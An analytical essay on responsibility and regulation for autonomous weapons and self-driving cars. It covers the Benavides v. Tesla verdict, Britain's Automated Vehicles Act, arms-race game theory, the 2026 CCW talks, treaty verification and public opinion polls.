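The Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radars, has the opposite strengths. Its behaviour is simple, so the officer who launches it can understand that it will dive on any matching radar in the area, and knows that he will have to answer for the result. But it responds to almost nothing except the radar signal. If the enemy parks the radar beside a clinic, the officer has a strong reason not to attack, but the Harpy can't respond to that reason. The Harpy may be under meaningful control during a ten-minute flight over open sea, where such a reason is very unlikely to arise, but not during a nine-hour flight over a populated province. Meaningful control therefore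 depends on the mission as much as on the weapon, which supports the Red Cross's proposal to limit how long and over what area such weapons operate.

The account doesn't specify how many reasons a machine must respond to, or whose. For example, a passenger may want the taxi to hurry while a cyclist wants it to stay back. No human driver responds to every good reason either, so a regulator would still need to decide how responsive the machine must be.

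### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a particular organisation to accept responsibility before a car drives itself. It divides responsibility between that organisation and the person in the car.

A company, which the Act calls the *authorised self-driving entity*, must answer for how the car drives. The regulator can fine it, order it to put problems right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or hides what it should disclose, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

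The person who could take over is the *user-in-charge*. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, this person commits no offence. He must still be fit to drive and make sure the car is insured. If the car signals him to take over, his immunity ends after a set transition period. The conditions of authorisation must ensure that he has enough time to prepare and that the car deals safely with any failure to respond. When no one in the car has this role, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

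Compensation works separately, under a 2018 Act. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victims and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, which could take years and require expensive experts.

These rules remove most of the moral crumple zone, but some of it may remain when the car hands back control. Some drivers take far longer than others to resume control, so a short transition period could make the slower ones answerable for crashes they had no time to prevent. The Act also doesn't protect anyone using a level 2 system, because that person is still legally the driver. The courts have yet to test any of this, since the full system is not yet in force.

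### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts have had to divide responsibility for a level 2 car without such a statute. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot software on. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he was pressing the accelerator to override Autopilot's 45 mph limit and had reached 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

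The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software also allowed it on this two-lane country road. When drivers ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot turned itself off, which the court called a "strikeout". Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that drivers could restore Autopilot by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash.

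McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road and that he knew it was his job to do so. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that he alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. The victims' lawyers alleged three defects: the software could be used on roads it wasn't designed for, it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it did not brake for objects outside the car's lane.

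In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation, but the jury added punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The total losses come from Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) and Tesla's shares from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026):

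| | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| All damages | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The victims reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict (Curley,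 *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

McGee was partly to blame, and not just a moral crumple zone, because he had his foot on the accelerator and could have stopped the car if he had looked up. The jury rejected the idea that his fault cancelled Tesla's. Tesla's best argument on appeal may be about causation, because the victims' own experts accepted that he might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

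The outcome also depended on who the victims were. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had died instead and the jury had divided the fault the same way, his family would have recovered nothing in most states, because he was more than half to blame.

### Proving a war crime

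The members of the CCW agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but they didn't specify which people. The doctrine that seems to fit best is *command responsibility*, which makes commanders answer for crimes that they should have stopped. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor who relied on it would have to prove roughly the following:

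1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime.
2. The commander knew about it, or should have known.
3. He failed to take all reasonable measures to prevent it or to have the offenders punished.
4. The crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

An autonomous weapon fails the first test because it isn't a soldier and can't have the intent that makes a killing a crime. The commander therefore has no subordinate's crime to answer for. A prosecutor could still use command responsibility if an operator committed a crime by launching the weapon, but would first have to prove the operator's guilt.

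The alternative is to charge the commander for his own decision. Suppose tests show a drone mistaking one tractor in 50 for an armoured vehicle, and an officer who has read the results sends it over farmland, where it kills a farmer. He has been reckless, but he didn't mean to attack civilians. For most crimes, the ICC's statute requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have interpreted this to mean that the accused wanted the result or was virtually certain of it. A 2 percent risk is far from virtual certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so the same officer might be convicted there and acquitted at the ICC. The United States, Russia and Israel don't belong to the ICC.

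This weakness predates autonomous weapons. In October 2015, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the attack was unintentional. Autonomy would make such cases harder to prosecute, because no gunner would have chosen the building and investigators would have to reconstruct why the software selected it.

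Governments are easier to hold responsible in principle. Under the law of war, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a drone picks the target. But victims still have to show that the attack was illegal, and lawful attacks can kill civilians. Victims also need a court that will hear their case. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, an American appeals court dismissed a suit by victims' families against the government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, about $250,000 for each victim, without admitting liability.

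### How liability changes what designers allow

These rules also affect how much autonomy a designer will grant. Suppose a carmaker's level 2 software causes $10 million of harm a year. Restricting it to motorways would prevent $6 million of that harm but cost the company $3 million in profit.

| Who pays for the harm | What the company saves by restricting the software | Is the restriction worth $3 million to the company? |
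|---|---|---|
| The driver pays everything | Nothing | No |
| The company pays a third | $2 million | No |
| The company pays everything | $6 million | Yes |

When drivers carry the liability, a company does best by automating as much as it can while keeping a person nominally in charge. Britain's approach puts far more of the liability on the company once it declares a car self-driving, which gives it good reason to wait until the car is ready and to keep its operating domain narrow. But a company may keep selling a very capable car as level 2 to avoid that liability. The Act partly deals with this by restricting the marketing of unauthorised cars as self-driving.

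Because of punitive damages, Tesla owes nearly twice the total losses that the jury found in *Benavides*. If every crash led to such an award, designers would be too cautious. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal warn that manufacturers will abandon new safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability encourages safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Both sides have an interest in the result. The business groups are more persuasive about the braking complaint, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and cause a crash behind it. Tesla could have met the other two complaints by limiting where Autopilot worked and locking out inattentive drivers for longer. Those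 changes would have given the system less autonomy without abandoning the feature.

Makers of weapons face much less pressure from the courts. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that military suppliers are not liable for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This encourages suppliers to disclose weaknesses they have found, but gives them little reason to look for more or to refuse a customer who wants more autonomy. A rule that depends on what a commander knew can even reward ignorance, because an officer who never read the drone's test results is harder to convict. An army could correct this by making someone sign for those results before each new use.

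Making the state pay for every civilian an autonomous weapon wrongly kills would help victims, but it would influence designers only if the money came from the weapon's budget rather than the general treasury. A military's rules can influence design more directly. Britain's air force had a version of the Brimstone missile that had to find its own targets. Because that did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, the air force asked in 2007 for a modification that let the crew choose the target with a laser.

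## Can limits hold when rivals compete?

British aircrews in Afghanistan could take the time to choose each Brimstone target because the Taliban had no aircraft to exploit the delay. Against an equally well-armed enemy, the same delay might lose a battle. The most common argument against limits on military autonomy is that if one side stops waiting for human approval, the other must do the same or lose.

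The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason American forces may need fully autonomous systems. WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* reports that in November 2026, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but also that "whoever wins, that side wins". Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS told WFTV that neither country has much incentive to restrict itself if it doesn't believe the other will.

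### When restraint is unstable

Suppose two rival states, North and South, both have drones that can find and attack vehicles by themselves. Each state has to decide whether an officer must still approve every strike. In the table, higher numbers are better, and North's score comes first.

| | South keeps approval | South drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **North drops approval** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

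If South keeps approval, North scores 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If South drops approval, North scores 2 by dropping it too and 0 by keeping it. North therefore does better by dropping approval whatever South does, and the same is true for South, so both drop it and score 2 when they could both have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep approval doesn't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

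The result depends on the numbers, however, and these leave out the harm a state's drones may do to its own side. Drones that act alone may attack friendly troops or start a war that nobody wanted. If a state that drops approval has to subtract the expected cost of such accidents from its score, its best choice changes:

| Expected cost of accidents | North's best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Drop approval, whatever South does |
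| Between 1 and 2 | Do the same as South |
| More than 2 | Keep approval, whatever South does |

An agreement is most useful when the cost is between 1 and 2. In that range, neither state wants to drop approval first, but each will if it expects the other to, so they need reassurance more than punishments.

Rivals also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the original table, without accident losses, applies every year and each state keeps approval until it discovers that the other has secretly dropped it, then drops its own for good. A state that cheats gains 1 point a year until it is caught and loses 1 point a year after that. If there is a 90 percent chance each year that the rivalry will continue on the same terms, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven years. If the chance is 60 percent, two years are enough. Limits are therefore weakest, and quick detection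 matters most, when states expect a war soon. If a surprise attack could win the war outright, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

The most doubtful number in the table is the zero, which is based on the assumption that the slower side loses. That is plausible for a ship under missile attack, but much less so for drones that hunt supply trucks. In Ukraine, most of the reported benefit of AI guidance has come from hitting targets despite jamming, usually after an operator has chosen them. If an officer's approval takes a few seconds and few targets escape as a result, a state can keep requiring it even when its rival doesn't. Like the argument from speed, the competition argument is therefore much stronger for last-second defences than for the weapons that campaigners most want to restrict.

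### Machines that react to each other

Letting weapons fire without human approval could help each side in a battle but also make an accidental war more likely. Suppose two navies send armed drone boats into the same strait. One boat mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. The boats on the other side return fire within a second and alert others nearby, which join in. A minute later, thirty boats have sunk. Every boat has behaved as its designers intended, and each navy has records showing that the other attacked it. Scharre calls this kind of escalation a "flash war".

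No known battle has started like this, but something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program set the pace of sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

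The contracts lost more than 5 percent of their value in four and a half minutes. The exchange's software then halted trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms' programs had stopped trading in individual shares because the prices looked wrong, and with so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he never intended to fill. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts still disagree about how much he or the fund contributed to the crash.

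The firms could test their own programs but not how all the firms' programs would behave together. Armies have a worse version of this problem because they keep their software secret from the enemy whose machines it will face.

War is also more dangerous because no one can pause both sides of a battle, as the exchange could pause all traders for five seconds, or undo a death as a trade can be cancelled. In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger. Boats have to travel and they run out of ammunition, so officers may have minutes to intervene in a clash, where traders had seconds. A weapon that stops firing also usually calms a fight, whereas programs that quit the market made prices fall further. It is therefore sensible to make most weapons hold fire when something unexpected happens, although a ship's missile defences may be an exception.

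Rivals have agreed on rules for this kind of danger before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other, because both feared a collision or a misunderstanding. Similar rules could forbid drones from returning fire automatically in peacetime. The United States and China have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September. A phone call can't stop an exchange of fire that lasts a minute, but it may keep the two governments from treating it as the start of a war.

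### Nuclear launch

Rivals have come closest to agreeing on a limit to AI's role in using nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to this for their own weapons in 2022. A month after the Lima meeting, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

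The table helps explain why they could agree. An accidental launch could destroy the country that made it, so the danger of an accident outweighs almost any advantage. Speed also matters less than it seems, because submarines could retaliate even after a surprise attack. It probably helped that neither government was known to want automatic launch. Russia has not made the same statement. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders, though a small crew of officers reportedly kept the final decision.

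The 2024 statement does not provide for inspection, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president with perhaps ten minutes to respond to an attack would depend on warning systems, and AI might determine what those systems report. A human could approve a launch because of a false alarm without violating the statement.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader but much less precise. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of "major" operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should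 work together to keep AI under human control. This proposal to cooperate contains no rule about operations of any size.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February. China says the United States and Russia must make substantial cuts before it accepts limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The Lima statement is useful, but it limited something neither side wanted to do, so it may be hard to extend to drones, which both sides are building.

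### The experts' draft

The main talks on conventional weapons take place in Geneva among the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts in 2016. In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out this wording in a speech that the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let governments discuss the content of possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

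The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This description is close to the American definition and would also cover ships' guns. The draft also deals with the law of war, legal reviews and accountability.

The delegates found it hardest to agree on the human role. In September 2025, they were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks. In March 2026, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". The difference is important because an officer who honestly misjudges what a drone will do has acted in good faith but may have had no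 control over it.

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft. During one week in March 2026, the number rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because a group of African states joined, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Of those, 66 were members of the CCW, about half its membership, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts' chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

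The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 164 states supported a resolution in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Russia voted against all three, and the United States voted against the third after supporting the first two. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by A News. These resolutions don't bind anyone, and many of the states that voted for them have no such weapons to give up. But the votes show that most governments want rules, and that the main obstacle is a few states that have the weapons or are building them.

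### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an AP report in the Los Angeles Times. Campaigners wanted states to finish within a year.

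About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

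Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under the mandate, states are instead to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will write it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reported. The president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate.

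This mandate goes further than the experts' previous one, because they must now write the instrument itself rather than just possible elements of it, and they can no longer avoid the question of its legal status. But it doesn't settle which weapons the rules will cover, how much human control they will require or whether they will be binding. Members will still decide by consensus in 2028, so the governments that blocked a binding treaty this time can do so again.

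Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, but she admitted that the secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. A diplomat who attended told AFP that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that "at least it remains a possibility". That assessment seems about right, though the greater danger may be an agreement in 2028 vague enough for every military power to sign without changing what it does.

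### Checking a software setting

Even a strict treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors under New START could count missiles, which are large and take years to build. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may be identical except for a line of code. An inspector could confirm on Monday that 1,000 drones all required approval, and the army could load different software on Tuesday. Armies also have good reasons not to show rivals their targeting software, since anyone who studied it could learn how to fool it.

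The hardware offers some clues, such as the missing antennas that investigators noted after the strike on Zaporizhzhia. But finding an antenna wouldn't prove that anyone had used it.

Checking what happened after a strike is more promising. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a method in 2013 that could work roughly like this:

1. For each strike, the army records what the operator saw, the order to attack and the software version.
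2. It computes a short code from the record, called a cryptographic hash, which would change if anyone altered the record.
3. It sends only the code to an international body, so the record itself stays secret.
4. If someone later challenges the strike, the army shows the record to inspectors, who check that it matches the code.

This would make it hard for an army to invent an approval after killing civilians, but an army could still leave a strike out of the records or log the approval of an officer who never looked at the screen. Inspectors would also need some way to link an explosion to the army responsible. In the example of North and South, verification only has to reveal cheating soon enough that the cheat expects to lose more than it gains, and a war with thousands of strikes would give inspectors many chances to find missing records.

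The Red Cross's proposed limits on where and how long autonomous weapons operate would be easier to enforce than a general duty to keep them under human control, because compliance is easier to check. Outsiders can often tell whether a drone attacked a town or spent six hours searching for targets, but not whether a person chose its target.

### Lasers and mines

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the CCW, does not provide for inspections, but it has held. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely.

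The ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently was easy to keep because it was narrow and armies gave up little. They could keep the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle sensors. Soldiers were also horrified by the idea of being blinded, and there were cheaper ways to stop an enemy, so armies didn't much want the banned weapons and had little reason to cheat.

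Anti-personnel mines were different because armies had used them for decades. When parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could agree only on restrictions, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban separately, and they finished it 14 months later, in 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the United States almost stopped using these mines after 1991, apart from those it kept in Korea for many years. In 2024, however, it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

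The ban was fairly easy to monitor. Mines stay in the ground, where mine-clearance teams can find and identify them, and members have to report their stocks every year. But monitoring didn't keep every member in the treaty. In 2025, after Russia had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, five members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) announced that they would withdraw, and Ukraine said it was suspending its membership. These countries had accepted the ban for years although Russia had never joined. They changed their minds when they thought they might have to fight Russia, as the competition argument would predict.

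Armies want autonomous weapons, as they wanted mines, but violations of a ban would be much harder to detect than minefields. A ban only on weapons that target people would be narrower, like the ban on blinding lasers, but armies may have to give up more to comply with it. Operators in Ukraine already use drones to hunt individual soldiers, and because jamming can cut the link between operator and drone, both armies have a reason to remove the operator.

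### A treaty without the main military powers

If the CCW fails again in 2028, the states that want a treaty could follow Canada's example or go through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In 2013, the Assembly voted to adopt a treaty on the arms trade after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it or given up a warhead because of it. The number of signatures would therefore be a poor measure of whether a treaty on autonomous weapons worked.

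The treaty would be better evidence that limits can hold if countries that make or need these weapons joined, because without them it would mainly bind countries that had nothing to give up. Turkey makes the Kargu-2, South Korea has an advanced arms industry and a hostile neighbour, and Ukraine has more experience of AI-guided drones than almost any other country.

The treaty would also need to change how the United States, Russia and China behave even if they don't join, as the mine ban seems to have done for a time with the United States. Customers might stop wanting their manufacturers' drones that can attack people unaided. American commanders might have to keep requiring an operator's approval for attacks in joint operations because allies' laws demand it. A government accused of breaking the rules might deny it instead of defending its right to use the weapon. The denial could be dishonest,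 but governments don't usually deny doing things they think are acceptable.

The treaty's hardest test would come when a member's neighbour fielded prohibited weapons. If members stayed in the treaty and relied on jammers, anti-drone guns and human-operated weapons, that would be strong evidence against the claim that each side must copy the other. If they left within a year or two, as five countries decided to leave the mine ban, the treaty would have worked only while its members felt safe.

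## Why the public is uneasy, and how far the unease tracks the risk

Most Americans don't want to ride in a driverless car, and in nearly every country polled, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. Some of this unease comes from misjudging the risk, and some is about things that crash rates don't measure.

### What people say about driverless cars

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Forty-three percent answered "not at all comfortable" and 28 percent "not too comfortable". Only 7 percent said they would be very or extremely comfortable.

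In January 2025, the motoring organisation AAA interviewed more than 1,000 drivers and found that 61 percent were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66 percent a year earlier, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust one rose from 9 to 13 percent. The biggest recent change was a jump in fear from 55 to 68 percent in a year, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. That jump came before the Cruise crash of October 2023. AAA's next survey after the crash showed no increase in fear, so the crash seems to have had little effect on national opinion, although it helped to end the company.

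In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 adults to choose between a car driven by an average person and a driverless car (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Sixty-one percent chose the person and 11 percent the driverless car. The question was probably about safety, because the next one asked which would be safer in 50 years. If so, most respondents disagree with the best evidence, which shows that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. But YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and no other company has published comparable evidence.

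People seem to have a rough sense of which conditions are riskier. In an April 2026 survey of 666 adults, respondents were most comfortable with driverless cars where speed limits are low and least comfortable in snow or ice (Neiss, 2026, in *Future of Transportation*). That fits what is known about the cars, since Waymo's published comparisons cover neither freeways nor snowy cities.

### What people say about autonomous weapons

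The largest published poll on autonomous weapons is Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Ipsos, working for campaigners who want a ban, asked 20,505 adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention". Overall, 61 percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. Only India had a majority in favour. Among opponents, who could give several reasons, two thirds said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 percent worried about technical failures.

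A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), suggests that people object mainly to one military use of AI. For the study, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six uses, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. The defence system got the least support in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint, only in Britain. Support might have been lower if the question had described an attack rather than a defence.

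People who thought AI was beneficial in general were much more likely to support its military uses. Surprisingly, people who thought AI was risky were also more likely to support them, though that link was weaker. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may want their own army to have a dangerous technology because they expect other armies to have it.

In the United States, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted more polls. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents think a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The pollster interviewed 1,976 adults online on 25 February, according to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). Taken literally, that requirement would forbid a warship's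 gun from firing by itself at a missile seconds away, but few respondents can have had that case in mind.

In March, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked 2,200 people whether the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Sixty-six percent said yes, but the question combined two issues, so nobody can tell how many were thinking only of surveillance.

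### How wording changes the answers

Support for autonomous weapons varies a great deal with the question:

| Question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Using them in war (28 countries, 2020–21) | 21 percent | 61 percent |
| Autonomous weapons, with no reasons given (Americans, published 2016) | 38 percent | 48 percent |
| The United States developing them (Americans, 2025) | 39 percent | 48 percent |
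| The United States developing them if other nations do so first (same poll) | 53 percent | 32 percent |

The 2025 Gallup figures are from Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Support trailed opposition by nine points but led by 21 when the question mentioned other nations, so the argument from competition persuades many voters as well as generals.

The 2016 figures are from an experiment Horowitz ran some years before he worked on the Pentagon's policy. He asked some Americans about autonomous weapons without context, and told others that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Support was higher among those told of a benefit. The result bears on the Martens clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners say autonomous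 weapons violate the clause. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) argues that it is too early to say so if opinion changes this easily.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found majority opposition to autonomous weapons, replied to Horowitz in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She said he had tested only reasons to like the weapons, and could have moved opinion the other way by mentioning dead civilians or malfunctions. She also thinks conscience is about what people consider right, not what they would accept for an advantage. In her survey, supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

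Carpenter is right that the experiment was one-sided, but later researchers tested the moral concerns directly. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans imagined a UN-backed campaign against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support shifted quickly towards it when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify targets. Telling them that officers would be responsible for any mistakes made no clear difference, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues describe a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The risk of error again changed people's views, but it did not matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or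 an aggressive state.

Most opponents say that machines should never kill, while many people, possibly not the same ones, would accept a machine that made fewer mistakes. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that how stable a person's opinion is depends on the strength of their moral conviction and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. Opposition based on results should weaken if the weapons improve, but nobody has yet shown that they make fewer mistakes in war.

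### After a machine makes a mistake

Psychologists have found that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict outcomes, such as how well business students had done, from information such as their applications. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it because its errors put them off, even if they had seen the human make larger ones.

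Worrying more about a machine's mistake than a person's is bad judgement when the task is forecasting, but it is reasonable with cars, as long as the company's overall record counts as well. If a man drives into a closed lane, we learn little about other drivers, but if one Waymo does it, thousands of cars with the same software may do so too.

In a second set of experiments, published in 2018, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. In one experiment, about a third of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three quarters did when they could change each one by up to ten points. Nearly as many chose it when they could make only much smaller changes. People seem to want some control, but not necessarily much.

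How safely designers can apply this finding depends on which controls they give people. Waymo's passengers can ask the car to pull over but can't steer, which gives them some control at little risk. A steering wheel would probably also reassure them, but using it could cause crashes.

### Machines that make moral decisions

Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reports nine studies of whether people want a human or a machine to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, such as whether to order a drone strike that might kill civilians. Participants preferred a human, partly because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. They objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well, but they minded less if it only advised a human.

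This aversion resembles the dignity argument of Asaro and Heyns and may help explain why so many people find that argument convincing, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

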